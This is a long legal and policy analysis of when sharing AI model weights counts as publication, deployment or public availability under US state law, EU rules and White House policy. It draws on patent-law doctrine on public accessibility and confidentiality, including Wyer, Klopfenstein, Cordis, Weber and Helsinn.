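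California's law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose model has been stolen and posted online therefore need not report it under this duty while nobody has been hurt. This is the sharpest difference from Europe, where developers must report the theft itself within five days. California's approach spares the state many reports about incidents without consequences, but the authorities may learn of a stolen frontier model from the news, or after an attack.

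The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment to include making a model foreseeably available to "one or more third parties", again with exceptions for development and evaluation. It was stricter on theft than California's law, because developers had to report the theft or inadvertent release of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely borrows California's definitions, apparently including the requirement of death or injury, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Under either version, transferring a model to one commercial partner counts as deployment.

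Neither state exempts a developer because it releases its model's weights openly. Posting a frontier model for anyone to download makes it available to third parties, so this also counts as deployment, and the developer must provide the same report as it would for a chatbot.

### The White House testing framework

The federal government, by contrast, reportedly exempts developers of open-weight models from its testing framework. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provides for government tests of some models before release, and on 4 August officials described the resulting framework to AI companies at a closed meeting. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills.

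Participation is voluntary, though executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety problems emerged later. People familiar with the matter expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the order lets the government access a model in the 30 days before its release, and officials could still review open models later if their abilities made a leap. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt from testing.

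The exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk alone. Nobody can recall open weights if a test goes badly a week after launch, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. As Bloomberg describes it, the exemption would also cover a model such as GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back that same month because of its hacking ability, and a review after release could do little more than warn defenders.

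But there are practical reasons not to delay open-weight releases. The US government has little power over Chinese laboratories, and it can test any weights it can download without asking permission. Delaying only American models might mainly help their Chinese competitors. The administration also wants an American open-weight industry. Guancha quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warning that a system of regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of completing any process. It also notes that 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, had signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, did not sign.

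The treatment of limited sharing depends on definitions that the White House has not released. The *Wall Street Journal* article describes open-weight models as those that developers let users download, run and customise. A model whose weights are shared with only ten chosen partners doesn't seem to fit that description, so it would presumably count as closed and be subject to testing if its hacking skills were strong enough. The timing of the test is less clear. If "release" means release to the public, a developer could give the weights to its partners first and submit the model for testing afterwards. The status of a gated download is even less certain, because a developer might call the model open to avoid the test while rejecting most applicants.

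The framework was still secret in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for its publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although they are the people who most need to know what "open" means in the framework.

### Proposals to license open weights, or to require them

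Some current proposals would make publication an obligation. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggested that Congress grant this protection to laboratories that agree to publish the weights of capable models at regular, announced intervals, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The proposal describes open weights as weights that a developer has made public and users can customise.

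Under that description, a release to a few partners would not qualify for the protection, but a release to twenty cloud companies would be a closer case. The think tank argues that Chinese models are cheap because any company with servers can offer them, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Twenty competing hosts might achieve much of the same effect, but individual users still could not run the model on their own hardware, which is the other benefit the proposal is meant to provide. If Congress took up the idea, it would have to decide whether its definition should include such limited releases.

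In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A month earlier, in *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) had asked what a ban on such models would look like and whether a government could implement one. A ban on new releases is at least conceivable, since only developers would have to comply, but a ban on possession would have to reach everyone who already has a copy.

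A milder measure would require developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. In the United States, this would face a constitutional objection, because courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone may speak. Whether the objection applies depends first on whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026) considers this unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

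The best precedents for developers come from the 1990s dispute over encryption, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

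This reasoning fits weights poorly. Programmers don't write them line by line, and people don't read 405 billion numbers to learn a colleague's ideas. Weights are closer to the working part of a machine, and courts give governments more room to regulate what a thing does than what it expresses. But researchers study weights directly and exchange them as part of scientific work, and a model's answers are much more like speech than most machines' output is. A court might also decide that publishing weights is partly expression and partly conduct, and then ask whether the restriction goes further than a substantial public interest requires.

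Vagle's advice is prudent because it does not depend on how that argument ends. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a system for censoring films. It held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a showing, and bear the burden of proof there, and that the court must rule promptly. If the same rules applied to weights, a licensing agency would have to justify each refusal before a judge within a short, fixed time, which would be demanding for officials who need weeks to test a model.

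The choice of trigger affects how strong the objection is. Prior restraints are hardest to justify when they restrict communication with the public, as a rule requiring a license to publish would. Requiring a license to sell a file to one carmaker looks more like ordinary commercial regulation, even though the Constitution also protects speech to a single listener. Lawmakers could therefore find it easier to defend control over limited sharing than over open release, even though only open release is impossible to undo.

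The table shows how each rule applies when a developer willingly gives a model's weights to one commercial partner that has promised not to pass them on.

| Rule | Trigger word | Does limited sharing meet it? | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules, section 734.7 | "Published" | No | Removes licence requirements |
| EU AI Act, Articles 3, 53 and 54 | "Placing on the market" | Yes, if the partner is in the EU or sells a product there that contains the model | Adds documentation, copyright and transparency duties |
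| EU AI Act, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | "Publicly available", under a free and open-source licence | No | Removes documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model has systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice, security | "Publicly available for download" | No | Removes the duty to secure the weights, and the same duty for weaker models |
| EU Code of Practice, incidents | "Exfiltration" | No, unless someone then steals the partner's copy | Adds a report within five days |
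| California, SB 53 | "Deploy" | Yes, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Adds a public transparency report |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | No; even a theft must lead to death or injury | Adds a report, normally within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "Deploy" | Yes, with similar exceptions | Adds duties close to California's |
| White House framework, August 2026 | "Open-weight" | Probably not, but the definition is secret | Removes voluntary testing before release |
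| Manhattan Institute proposal | "Open-weight" | No | Would help a laboratory earn antitrust protection |

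## Public accessibility in patent law

Several of these rules depend on whether weights are "publicly available" but don't settle the borderline cases. Patent law has a more developed test, which courts and patent offices have applied to theses, posters and products sold to a single customer.

### Why earlier disclosure defeats a patent

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor tells the public how the invention works. American courts treat this exchange as something like a contract. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals (CCPA), the predecessor of today's Federal Circuit, reasoned in *In re Bayer* (1978) that if the public already has access to an invention, the inventor has nothing left to offer and cannot patent it. Lawyers call whatever the public already had "prior art".

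Under American law, inventors can defeat their own patents if they disclose an invention and then wait more than a year to apply. In three of the four American cases below, the inventor was the source of the disclosure, much as a developer is when it shares weights.

Congress added the term "printed publication" to the Patent Act in 1836, when printers set type by hand. *The "Printed Publication" Bar as Applied to Presentations Made at Scientific Conferences* (Ricks, 2005) recounts that courts were still reasoning from the economics of printing in 1958, when the CCPA decided *In re Tenney*. The court observed that nobody would set type for a single copy, so a printed document had probably circulated. Microfilm was as convenient for making one copy as for making many, so the existence of a microfilm was not evidence that it had circulated, and the court held that it was not a printed publication.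 The same reasoning would exclude almost every computer file, since a file is also as easy to copy once as many times.

### The American test

The court changed its approach in a case about a cable junction box. Wyer applied for an American patent in November 1976, but the Australian Patent Office had opened his matching Australian application to public inspection in August 1974. It kept microfilm copies at its main office and five sub-offices, where visitors could read the pages on a screen or buy paper prints. No evidence showed that anyone had done either. Wyer argued that if a document counted merely because people could see and copy it, the original Declaration of Independence would be a printed publication.

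The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals abandoned the separate requirements of printing and publication in *In re Wyer* (1981), because modern copying and data storage had made the distinction useless. Under its test, information in any form, including on magnetic disc or tape, is a printed publication if people interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject, "exercising reasonable diligence, can locate it". They must also be able to recognise and understand the essentials of the invention from what they find, without further research or experiment, though later opinions often leave out this requirement.

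The court treated the number of copies, the inventor's intentions and any effort to distribute the material as useful evidence, but not as necessary or decisive. Anyone who claims that something is a printed publication has to prove that it was accessible. Wyer lost, but the court declined to rule that every microfilm in a foreign patent office qualifies.

A document can count as publicly accessible even if nobody has read it. The Federal Circuit's *Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Amneal Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2018) concerned Jazz's patents on a computer system for controlling the distribution of Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug whose active ingredient is also misused as a date-rape drug. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration announced a public meeting about Xyrem in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a link to a page for the meeting papers. The papers were online at least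 two months before the date that mattered for the patents.

The court upheld the finding that the papers were public, despite Jazz's objection that the Federal Register is enormous and that nobody had shown the papers to be searchable. The relevant reader, a pharmacist or computer scientist familiar with computerised drug distribution, would have had good reason to look for notices about drug safety and abuse. Amneal, which was challenging the patents, did not have to show that any such reader had received the papers.

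This rule makes sense for patents, since it is often impossible to prove who read a paper years ago, but it is less convincing for weights. Suppose a developer posts a model by mistake and deletes it an hour later, and complete server logs show that nobody downloaded it. Patent law could still treat the model as public, even though no outsider has it. A regulator borrowing the rule could therefore presume that openly posted weights are public, but let the developer rebut this by showing that nobody took a copy. A developer that used BitTorrent could rarely show this, because it cannot see every transfer.

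### Fourteen slides and a thesis

Carol Klopfenstein and her colleagues had found that extruding soy fibre twice strengthened its cholesterol-lowering effect. In October 1998 they displayed fourteen printed slides about this on poster boards for two and a half days at a meeting of cereal chemists, and the next month for less than a day at Kansas State University. They handed out no copies, and no library or database catalogued the slides. Klopfenstein and a colleague applied for a patent two years later, and the patent office refused it because of the display.

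They argued that a printed publication requires distribution or indexing. The Federal Circuit's *In re Klopfenstein* (2004) answers with the example of a billboard that describes an invention to specialists for months. Nobody distributes or indexes a billboard, yet the interested public can plainly see it. To decide whether a temporary display had been accessible enough, the court weighed four factors:

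- **Length of the display.** More time gives viewers a better chance to take in the information and keep it. These slides were up for about three days in total.
- **Expertise of the audience.** Specialists are more likely to notice and remember what is new. Many of the viewers were cereal chemists or had similar skills.
- **Expectation that viewers will not copy.** A licence, a non-disclosure agreement, anti-copying software, a simple notice or professional custom can create one. Here there was none, and anyone could take notes or photographs.
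- **Ease of copying.** Eight slides had short bullet points, at most three to a slide, and only a few of those slides contained anything new.

All four factors favoured a finding of publication, so the inventors lost. The court did not explain what should happen when the factors conflict, which makes the test hard to apply in advance. Ricks wanted Congress to override the decision and give courts clearer guidance, because a scientist who does not keep up with patent law can lose a patent by presenting at a conference.

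The Federal Circuit also noted that a purely oral talk, without slides or copies, is not a printed publication, and that slides shown briefly during a talk may not be one either. This limit matters less for patent applications filed since March 2013, for which the statute also covers inventions "otherwise available to the public". According to *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art* (2024), part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, this can include a talk at a scientific meeting or a demonstration at a trade show.

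In *Bayer*, access to a thesis was too narrow to count as public disclosure. Bayer wrote the master's thesis in chemistry at the University of Toledo and defended it before three faculty members. The university library received it in spring 1966 but did not finish processing it until 7 March 1967, eight days after the cut-off for a disclosure to count against Bayer's patent application.

The patent office argued that the three committee members knew about the thesis, could have asked the library for it and were free to tell anyone else. The CCPA agreed that access for part of the public can be enough, but only if it supports a presumption that "the public concerned with the art would know of" the invention. Access for three academics judging a degree did not support that presumption. The court contrasted this with a manufacturer's catalogue, which goes directly to people in the trade and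 may inform them better than a single copy in a library.

A developer that gives its weights to three evaluators is in a similar position to Bayer. The evaluators can examine the model, but other people in the field may not know that it exists, let alone how to get it. The case offers less reassurance about further sharing, because an evaluator who passes on the file gives the next person the whole model, whereas a committee member who talked about the thesis would have spread some of its ideas.

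### One free recipient in Europe

The patent office's argument in *Bayer* would have been more likely to succeed in Europe. Article 54(2) of the European Patent Convention defines the "state of the art", the European term for prior art. Vigand, in *Does a technological black box constitute prior art in European patent law*, paraphrases the definition as including anything made available to the public before the filing date by written or oral description, by use or otherwise. A product sold before that date can therefore count as prior art, just as a document can.

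The boards of appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) have set a low threshold for public availability. *The concept of "the public"*, a chapter of the EPO's case-law book, treats information as generally public if "even just one single member of the public" can gain access to it and understand it, provided that person has no duty of secrecy. Under the EPO Board of Appeal's decision *T 0482/89 (Power supply unit)* (1990), a single sale to a buyer with no such duty makes the article public, even without proof that anyone else knew of it.

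A sale can count as public disclosure even if the buyer is not an expert. The EPO's *Making available to a person not skilled in the art* contrasts this with a lecture, which counts only if the audience includes people who can understand it. This is probably because a lecture is over once the speaker stops, while the owner of an object can take it to an expert later. Likewise, a hospital administrator with a copy of a model's weights can give it to an engineer.

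Meetings with a restricted audience can also count as public disclosure. The EPO's *A limited circle of people* gives the examples of a course and a demonstration for potential customers on company premises. Copies help to settle whether what was presented became public. In the EPO Board of Appeal's *T 0877/90 (T-cell growth factor/HOOPER)* (1992), a paper handed out at a meeting was available to the public, but it was doubtful whether the talk at the same meeting was.

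American courts thus consider how likely the relevant field was to learn of an invention, while the EPO boards can treat it as public once a single recipient is free to pass it on. Under the European rule, the model weights that the German carmaker bought are not public if it promised not to share them. If it made no promise and has no other duty of secrecy, they become public at once, although only one company has them.

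That result reflects the developer's loss of control well, because once a holder may lawfully pass the file on, the developer can no longer predict who will have it in a year. But it overstates how available the model is, since a stranger who wants it still has to persuade the carmaker to hand it over.

### Products that nobody else can make

People who receive a model's weights usually can't train the same model themselves, and often can't explain how it works. The Enlarged Board of Appeal, the European Patent Office's highest judicial body, dealt with a similar problem in July 2025. Mitsui Chemicals had a patent on a material for sealing solar cells. Borealis opposed the patent, relying on an earlier polymer called ENGAGE 8400, which was on the market although its exact manufacturing method was secret.

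The Enlarged Board had written in an earlier opinion, G 1/92, that a product's composition is part of the state of the art when the product is available and skilled people can analyse and reproduce it. Mitsui argued that a product nobody else could make was therefore not prior art at all.

In *G 0001/23* (2025), the EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal rejected this argument because it would leave the state of the art empty. If skilled people could use only materials that they were able to make, they would also have to be able to make the ingredients, and the ingredients of those ingredients. Eventually they would reach chemical elements or crude oil, which people take from nature rather than make, so no material would qualify. The Board concluded that a skilled person need only be able to "obtain and possess" the product.

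When a product becomes public, so does every property that buyers could discover by analysing it, even if nobody does. The Board compared this to a library book that no one has ever borrowed. A product that later leaves the market remains part of the state of the art, though it may be hard to prove what it contained. The Board left open whether a property counts if finding it is technically possible but would take excessive effort.

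Applied to weights, the decision means that a model can be public even if no recipient could afford to train it again and its training data and methods are still secret. The Board's example was Coca-Cola, which anyone can buy although the recipe is unknown. Anyone who holds a weights file can read every number in it, but working out what those numbers do may take years of research. This is close to the question that the Board left open.

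A model may also have abilities that nobody has noticed. The EPO's *General principles*, examiner guidance that predates G 1/23, distinguishes a product's intrinsic features from characteristics that appear only under specially chosen conditions. The first medical use of a known substance is one such characteristic, and selling the substance does not make that use public. An ability to find security flaws that appears only after fine-tuning looks similar. Rewarding the person who discovers a new use makes sense in patent law, but a rule about releasing weights should not make the same exception, because anyone who receives the weights also receives the undiscovered ability.

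Under the same guidance, when visitors see a machine in a factory, only what an expert could learn from the outside becomes public. When someone buys the machine without conditions, the buyer also gains whatever taking it apart would reveal. A user of a hosted chatbot is like the visitor, and someone who holds the model's weights is like the buyer.

### Applying the test to a file of weights

In a patent case, the invention determines who the interested public is. For soy fibre, it is cereal chemists, and for a drug-distribution database, it is pharmacists and computer scientists. Nothing comparable determines the public for model weights, so lawmakers would have to choose it. A sensible default is people who can download a model and run it with standard software. The choice matters when a file circulates only on specialist forums, where an AI engineer might find it in minutes and most other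 people never would. If a rule is meant to warn of cyberattacks, the relevant public should include attackers with that level of skill, even if they have no interest in research.

"Locating" also needs a narrower meaning. Someone who finds a document can normally read it, but someone who finds a model's name, research paper and licence page may still be unable to get the weights. The test should therefore require a copy that people can obtain. A public page with an application form does not meet this requirement if the developer rejects most applicants. Search engines and catalogues can help people find a copy, but a listing is not enough if they cannot obtain one.

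The second half of the *Wyer* test is useful here if "understand the invention" is replaced with "run the model". Encrypted weights would fail this test if only the developer had the key. Weights released without a description of the architecture would also fail if working it out required real research. The omission would matter little if the model used a standard architecture that an engineer could identify in an afternoon.

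Hardware is a more common obstacle. In the closest precedent, *Wyer*, people could not read the microfilm without magnification, but the CCPA still found it accessible, noting that the Australian offices supplied viewing equipment. On that reasoning, people need only reasonable access to the equipment, so being able to rent the chips is enough.

An EPO decision excerpted by the blog Just Patent Law (2016) concerned an easier case, in which customers had bought simulation software and could carry out the method in a later patent simply by running the software on a general-purpose computer. The board counted these customers as members of the public because any interested person could have acquired a copy.

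Suppose instead that a model is so large that only its developer and two cloud companies can run it, and both companies refuse. Under *Wyer*, one could argue that the weights are not accessible yet. The standard in *G 1/23*, that a person can obtain and possess the product, fits weights better. A holder can store the file until hardware becomes cheaper or a cloud company agrees to run the model, and the developer cannot take the file back. If publication depended on hardware, the publication date would also shift with the rental market for computing, and nobody could identify it with confidence.

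### A model at a closed workshop

Suppose a developer holds a two-day workshop open only to thirty invited researchers and puts a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a server in the room. Attendees can copy the file, and the developer has not asked them to refrain from copying it or to keep it secret.

The first *Klopfenstein* factor is the length of the display. The 405-gigabyte version of the model takes about 54 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so two days is ample. Each extra hour helps viewers absorb a little more from slides, but extra time matters little for weights once someone could have finished copying them.

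The attendees are experts, so the second factor also favours publication. It deserves less weight than it had in *Klopfenstein*, since people can copy a model without understanding or remembering it. On the third factor, the developer has given no notice and signed no agreement, so it has little reason to expect restraint unless restraint is customary in the field.

For model weights, ease of copying matters most. Copying a file reproduces the weights exactly, whereas a viewer who takes notes on a poster may miss something. If the developer blocked copying and only let attendees ask the model questions, they would leave without any of the weights, however long the workshop lasted and however expert they were. It would then make little sense to weigh time and expertise against ease of copying, as the court did for slides.

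With copying allowed, all four factors favour treating the model as published, but an American court might still hesitate. The cereal chemists' slides were shown to a wide variety of people, whereas the developer chose these thirty people. The *Klopfenstein* factors do not directly measure how hard it was to gain admission. *Bayer* is relevant here, and if few people outside the workshop know about the model, a court could not easily presume that the wider field does.

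The developer's position weakens if attendees take copies. The court designed the four factors for material that nobody had distributed, and unrestricted copies are stronger evidence of publication. In a 1985 case that the Federal Circuit reviewed in *Jazz*, between 50 and 500 cell-culture specialists heard a paper at a conference, and at least six people received copies without restrictions, which was enough to count as publication. But that conference was open to anyone interested in the subject, and the court has since treated a meeting's size and openness as important, so six copies from a closed workshop would be weaker evidence.

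Under the European rule, the workshop would probably make the model public as soon as one attendee with no duty of secrecy could copy the file, even if nobody did. A signed confidentiality agreement from every attendee should prevent this, and would also help the developer in an American court. Attendees could still leave with thirty copies of the weights unless the developer kept the weights on its own server.

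## Confidentiality: when a recipient does not count as the public

A signed secrecy agreement is the clearest way to share weights without making them public, but American patent law does not require a signature. Judges look for an expectation of confidentiality, meaning an agreement, policy or custom under which recipients should not pass the material on. When they find one, they are reluctant to treat the recipients as the public, even if every recipient has a copy.

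### Contract, policy and custom

This expectation is easiest to prove when it comes from a contract, because a court can read the contract and see who signed it. An organisation's policy can create the same expectation among its staff or people who attend its meetings. According to the USPTO manual, documents that circulate only inside an organisation are not printed publications, however many copies exist, if the organisation has a confidentiality policy or agreement. In *In re George* (1987), the patent office's appeals board accepted an unwritten policy because the research reports went only to people who understood it.

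Professional custom can make a disclosure confidential even when the recipient has promised nothing and works elsewhere, such as a colleague who reads a draft. Custom is harder to prove, since someone has to testify about how people in the field normally behave.

A private intention to keep something secret does not make a disclosure confidential. Recipients can't respect a wish nobody has told them about, and an inventor about to lose a patent could claim, years later, to have meant the document to stay private. Courts therefore want some outward sign of confidentiality. Mintz (2018) describes a dispute over a product catalogue in which the patent owner, Nobel, had no evidence that the manufacturer ever handed out the catalogue in confidence. The catalogue did not even have a marking such as "draft" to suggest it was not meant for the public, and the court treated it as public.

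A developer that sends weights to a contractor and only assumes the contractor will realise they are private has not established confidentiality. A confidentiality clause in the contract would establish it, and so would a company policy that the contractor knows about.

### Six teachers and two companies

In 1980 Julio Palmaz, a junior doctor at a Californian hospital, wrote a paper about stents, the small tubes that hold blood vessels open. He gave copies to about six of his teachers when he presented the work, and later to two companies, Vascor and Shiley, that he hoped would develop the device. In 1983 he revised the paper and gave it to a technician, to a doctor at the University of Texas, and to the university itself. He applied for a patent in 1985. When Cordis later sued Boston Scientific for infringing that patent, Boston Scientific argued that the papers had already made the invention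 public.

In *Cordis v. Boston Scientific* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor had not made his papers public by sharing them with a limited group, although no recipient had a legal duty of secrecy. For the recipients who were his teachers and colleagues, the court relied on custom. An expert for Cordis testified that academic and medical departments around the world treat such papers as confidential. Boston Scientific offered little in response beyond its own expert's statement that the recipients were under no obligation, which the court did not consider decisive. The court also wanted inventors to be able to discuss their work with colleagues without risking their patents.

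The companies were a harder case because Vascor's agreement did not mention confidentiality and Shiley's stated that the company "shall not be committed to keep secret" anything Palmaz submitted. The court thought Shiley had probably included this term to avoid a lawsuit over an accidental disclosure. Palmaz testified that he had asked for confidentiality in later discussions and that both companies had kept the paper to themselves. Boston Scientific had not shown that companies like these would tell outsiders about such a paper, give it to people who asked, or gain anything by releasing it.

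This result is generous to the inventor. Under the European rule, Shiley would probably have counted as a member of the public, because its agreement left it free to pass the paper on. The American approach usefully considers what happened to the document, but that is harder to establish for weights. A regulator would need to know whether a company had quietly copied the file to a subsidiary, and the company's assurance is weak evidence.

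Custom is an even weaker basis for confidentiality. Some AI researchers share unpublished work in confidence, but many pass models around within their circles, as Solaiman warned. A developer relying on custom would need testimony about the practice for weights in particular, and that practice may not be settled.

Recipients' incentives also differ. A carmaker that has paid for a model does not want its competitors to have it, so it has the same reason to stay silent as a company considering a new stent. A university group that has published results may want other groups to reproduce them, which is much easier with the weights.

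### Manuals behind a locked door

Weber makes industrial machines that slice meat and cheese. Its competitor Provisur sued it for infringing two patents, and Weber replied that its own operating manuals had described the invention first. Weber therefore argued that its manuals were public, while Provisur argued that they were confidential.

Weber made its case in an inter partes review, in which a patent office tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, reconsiders a granted patent. In 2022 the tribunal sided with Provisur. It counted only ten customers who had received the manuals. A copyright notice in each manual prohibited reproducing or transferring it "in any way", and Weber's terms of sale said that drawings and other documents remained Weber's property. Foley & Lardner's *What is a “Printed Publication?”* reports that the tribunal also relied on a widespread expectation of confidentiality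 in the industry.

Provisur Technologies' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, describes some of the evidence. One customer kept its manual in a wire cage behind a locked door. A Weber witness had not seen a competitor's manual in 31 years in the business. Weber required approval from its "CEO of sales" before anyone released documentation. The petition is one side's account, but these findings suggest that the confidentiality terms were followed in practice.

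The Federal Circuit nevertheless reversed the tribunal in *Weber, Inc. v. Provisur Technologies, Inc.* (2024). The court gave the copyright notice little weight because it allowed customers to copy the manual for internal use and Weber told customers who resold a slicer to give the manual to the buyer. Claiming to own a document also does not prevent a company from making it public. The court also relied on testimony that people could get a manual by buying a slicer or asking an employee, and that Weber had made manuals accessible at some trade shows and in its showrooms.

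The main difference from *Cordis* was purpose. Palmaz had shared his paper with colleagues and possible investors in a setting where people expected discretion, whereas Weber had written its manuals to explain the machines to their users. A restrictive notice can still help keep a document from counting as public when the surrounding practice supports it. In *Northern Telecom v. Datapoint* (1990), about fifty organisations had received reports on a military computer project, but the reports were not public because the notice banned further dissemination and only people on the project could use the library that held them.

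The *Weber* decision depended on more than the sale, so Provisur overstated it in complaining that it made any manual that comes with a product automatically public. Provisur's objection to how the judges handled the evidence was stronger. According to the petition, the tribunal had not believed the employees who said that Weber would have given anyone a manual on request, and had found only one release to a non-customer, a former intern writing a university thesis. The judges cited the employees' testimony without discussing the tribunal's doubts. If the tribunal was right, Weber would have refused a stranger who asked for a manual, and the restriction was effective against everyone except buyers.

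### Closed meetings and trade shows

A meeting can restrict who attends without being confidential. The surgeon Mark Barry sued Medtronic, a maker of surgical tools, for infringing his patents on spinal surgery. Medtronic challenged the patents with a video and slides about the same kind of operation. According to the law firm Finnegan, surgeons had received the video at three conferences attended by 20 to 55 people, and the slides at two of them. Vorys' *When is a Disclosure Considered a Prior Art “Printed Publication”?* explains that one of these meetings was open only to members of the Spinal Deformity Study Group, while the others were programmes for surgeons more generally.

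The patent office tribunal had found the material inaccessible without distinguishing between the open and closed meetings. According to Justia's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Barry* (2018), the appeal court set this finding aside because the tribunal had not considered all the relevant factors. The tribunal then had to consider the size and nature of each meeting, whether interested outsiders could attend, and whether the participants expected confidentiality. The court, as quoted by Mondaq, explained that a group's "policies or practices" could create that expectation without any formal duty. The USPTO manual describes the video and slides as found publicly accessible, but the appeal court only sent that question back to the tribunal.

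In a separate case, Medtronic also argued that Barry had lost his rights by using the technique in operations before he applied for a patent. This argument concerned "public use", another category of prior art, but raised a similar point about confidentiality. In the opinion excerpted in *CAFC explores "public use" in Barry v. Medtronic; Barry wins* (2019), the court accepted that operating-room staff can have an implied duty of confidentiality. It also noted that very few of them could see clearly what Barry was doing, because they had to stay away from the sterile area or a drape blocked their view. Someone who sees part of an operation learns less than the surgeon knows, but an engineer who helps a partner install a model can copy all of it. Keeping weights confidential therefore depends more on an implied duty than keeping Barry's technique confidential did.

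In *GoPro v. Contour* (2018), GoPro challenged Contour's camera patents using a product catalogue that GoPro had distributed at a trade show for dealers in action-sports vehicles and accessories. The show was closed to the public, but the court found the catalogue public because more than 1,000 people attended and GoPro placed no restrictions on what they did with it. The guest list limited who could get a copy first, but GoPro presumably hoped that the dealers would then show the catalogue to as many customers as possible.

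A developer can make the same mistake with a gated download. Checking that every applicant works at a university limits who can download the weights, but it creates no expectation about who gets them next unless the recipients have also agreed not to pass them on.

### When a high price limits access

A high price can restrict access as effectively as a list of approved recipients. In the Federal Circuit's *Centripetal Networks, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2021), Cisco used the user guide for an older Sourcefire product to challenge two of Centripetal's network-security patents. Sourcefire had sent the guide on CD-ROM to 586 customers over about two years. Centripetal objected that the guide was available only to people willing to pay $25,000 for the product, and that the online copy was behind a password.

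The court rejected the objection. Sourcefire's prices ranged from $1,385 to £25,000, and at least some of the buyers were skilled in the field. The guide also expressly permitted users to copy and distribute it for non-commercial purposes, so an interested person could have asked a customer for a copy. Orrick's *User Manuals, Reverse Engineering Reports, and Other Commercial Documents* (2020) adds that Sourcefire advertised the system to the general public.

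Ehler (2023), in *The Printed Publication Bar and the Price of Publicly Available Information*, criticises the outcome. Ehler argues that a patent is a bargain with the whole public, so whether a document counts as available should not depend on the ability to spend $25,000. Corporations can easily pay that to see a manual, but most individuals and small businesses cannot. Ehler also thinks the decision widens the gap between large patent owners and independent inventors.

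The criticism is weaker in this case because the cheapest product cost much less than $25,000 and customers could give the guide away. It would be stronger for an expensive document that buyers could not share. When Provisur pointed to the price of Weber's slicers, which sold for up to $700,000, the Federal Circuit replied that the relevant public was the companies that could afford them. That definition makes cost almost irrelevant, because it excludes anyone who can't pay from the public whose access matters.

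Charging for model weights should not count as restricting their publication if buyers have no duty to keep them secret. Suppose a developer sells copies of a model for $5 million to any company that wants one and sets no limits on sharing. The price excludes almost everyone at first, but a hostile government could pay it, and any one buyer could lawfully put the file online for free.

Centripetal lost again in April 2026, in the Federal Circuit's *Centripetal Networks, LLC v. Keysight Technologies, Inc*. The document was a Cisco user guide on a web page, and the patent concerned the decryption and inspection of network traffic. Centripetal argued only that Keysight had not shown the page to be searchable or indexed. The court found sufficient evidence in an archived copy of the page from before the relevant date and an expert's statement that a skilled person would have looked for and found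 manuals from vendors in the field. Nobody raised confidentiality, so the decision does not change the rule on it. Both *Centripetal* opinions are nonprecedential, so later panels of the court need not follow them, whereas they must follow *Cordis* and *Weber*.

### A confidential sale still counts as a sale

Secrecy does not protect an inventor from every kind of prior art. In 2001 the Swiss company Helsinn agreed to supply a drug against chemotherapy-induced nausea to MGI Pharma, an American distributor that had to keep the dose confidential. The companies announced the deal but not the dose, and Helsinn applied for a patent on that dose almost two years later. Teva, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the patent was invalid because the invention had been "on sale" more than a year before the application.

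The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Helsinn Healthcare v. Teva Pharmaceuticals* (2019) that an inventor's sale to a buyer who must keep the invention secret can still place the invention "on sale". Courts had long read the phrase this way, and Congress kept the phrase when it rewrote the patent statute in 2011. Helsinn argued that the new text also required a sale to make the invention available to the public, because it added the words "otherwise available to the public". The Court did not think those words were enough to overturn a settled meaning.

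The ruling did not mean that the dose had become public. The statute lists "on sale" and "printed publication" as separate categories, and the rule about sales has a different purpose, which is to stop an inventor from earning money from an invention in secret for years before starting the limited term of a patent. Provisur Technologies emphasised in its petition that an inter partes review can consider patents and printed publications but not sales, so a challenger could not have used Helsinn's confidential contract in one.

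California's definition of deployment and the EU's concept of placing a model on the market work like the rule about sales, in that both cover a sale to one carmaker even if it comes with a promise of secrecy. *Helsinn* does not establish that confidential sharing amounts to publication, nor does *Cordis* establish that a confidential sale has no legal consequences.

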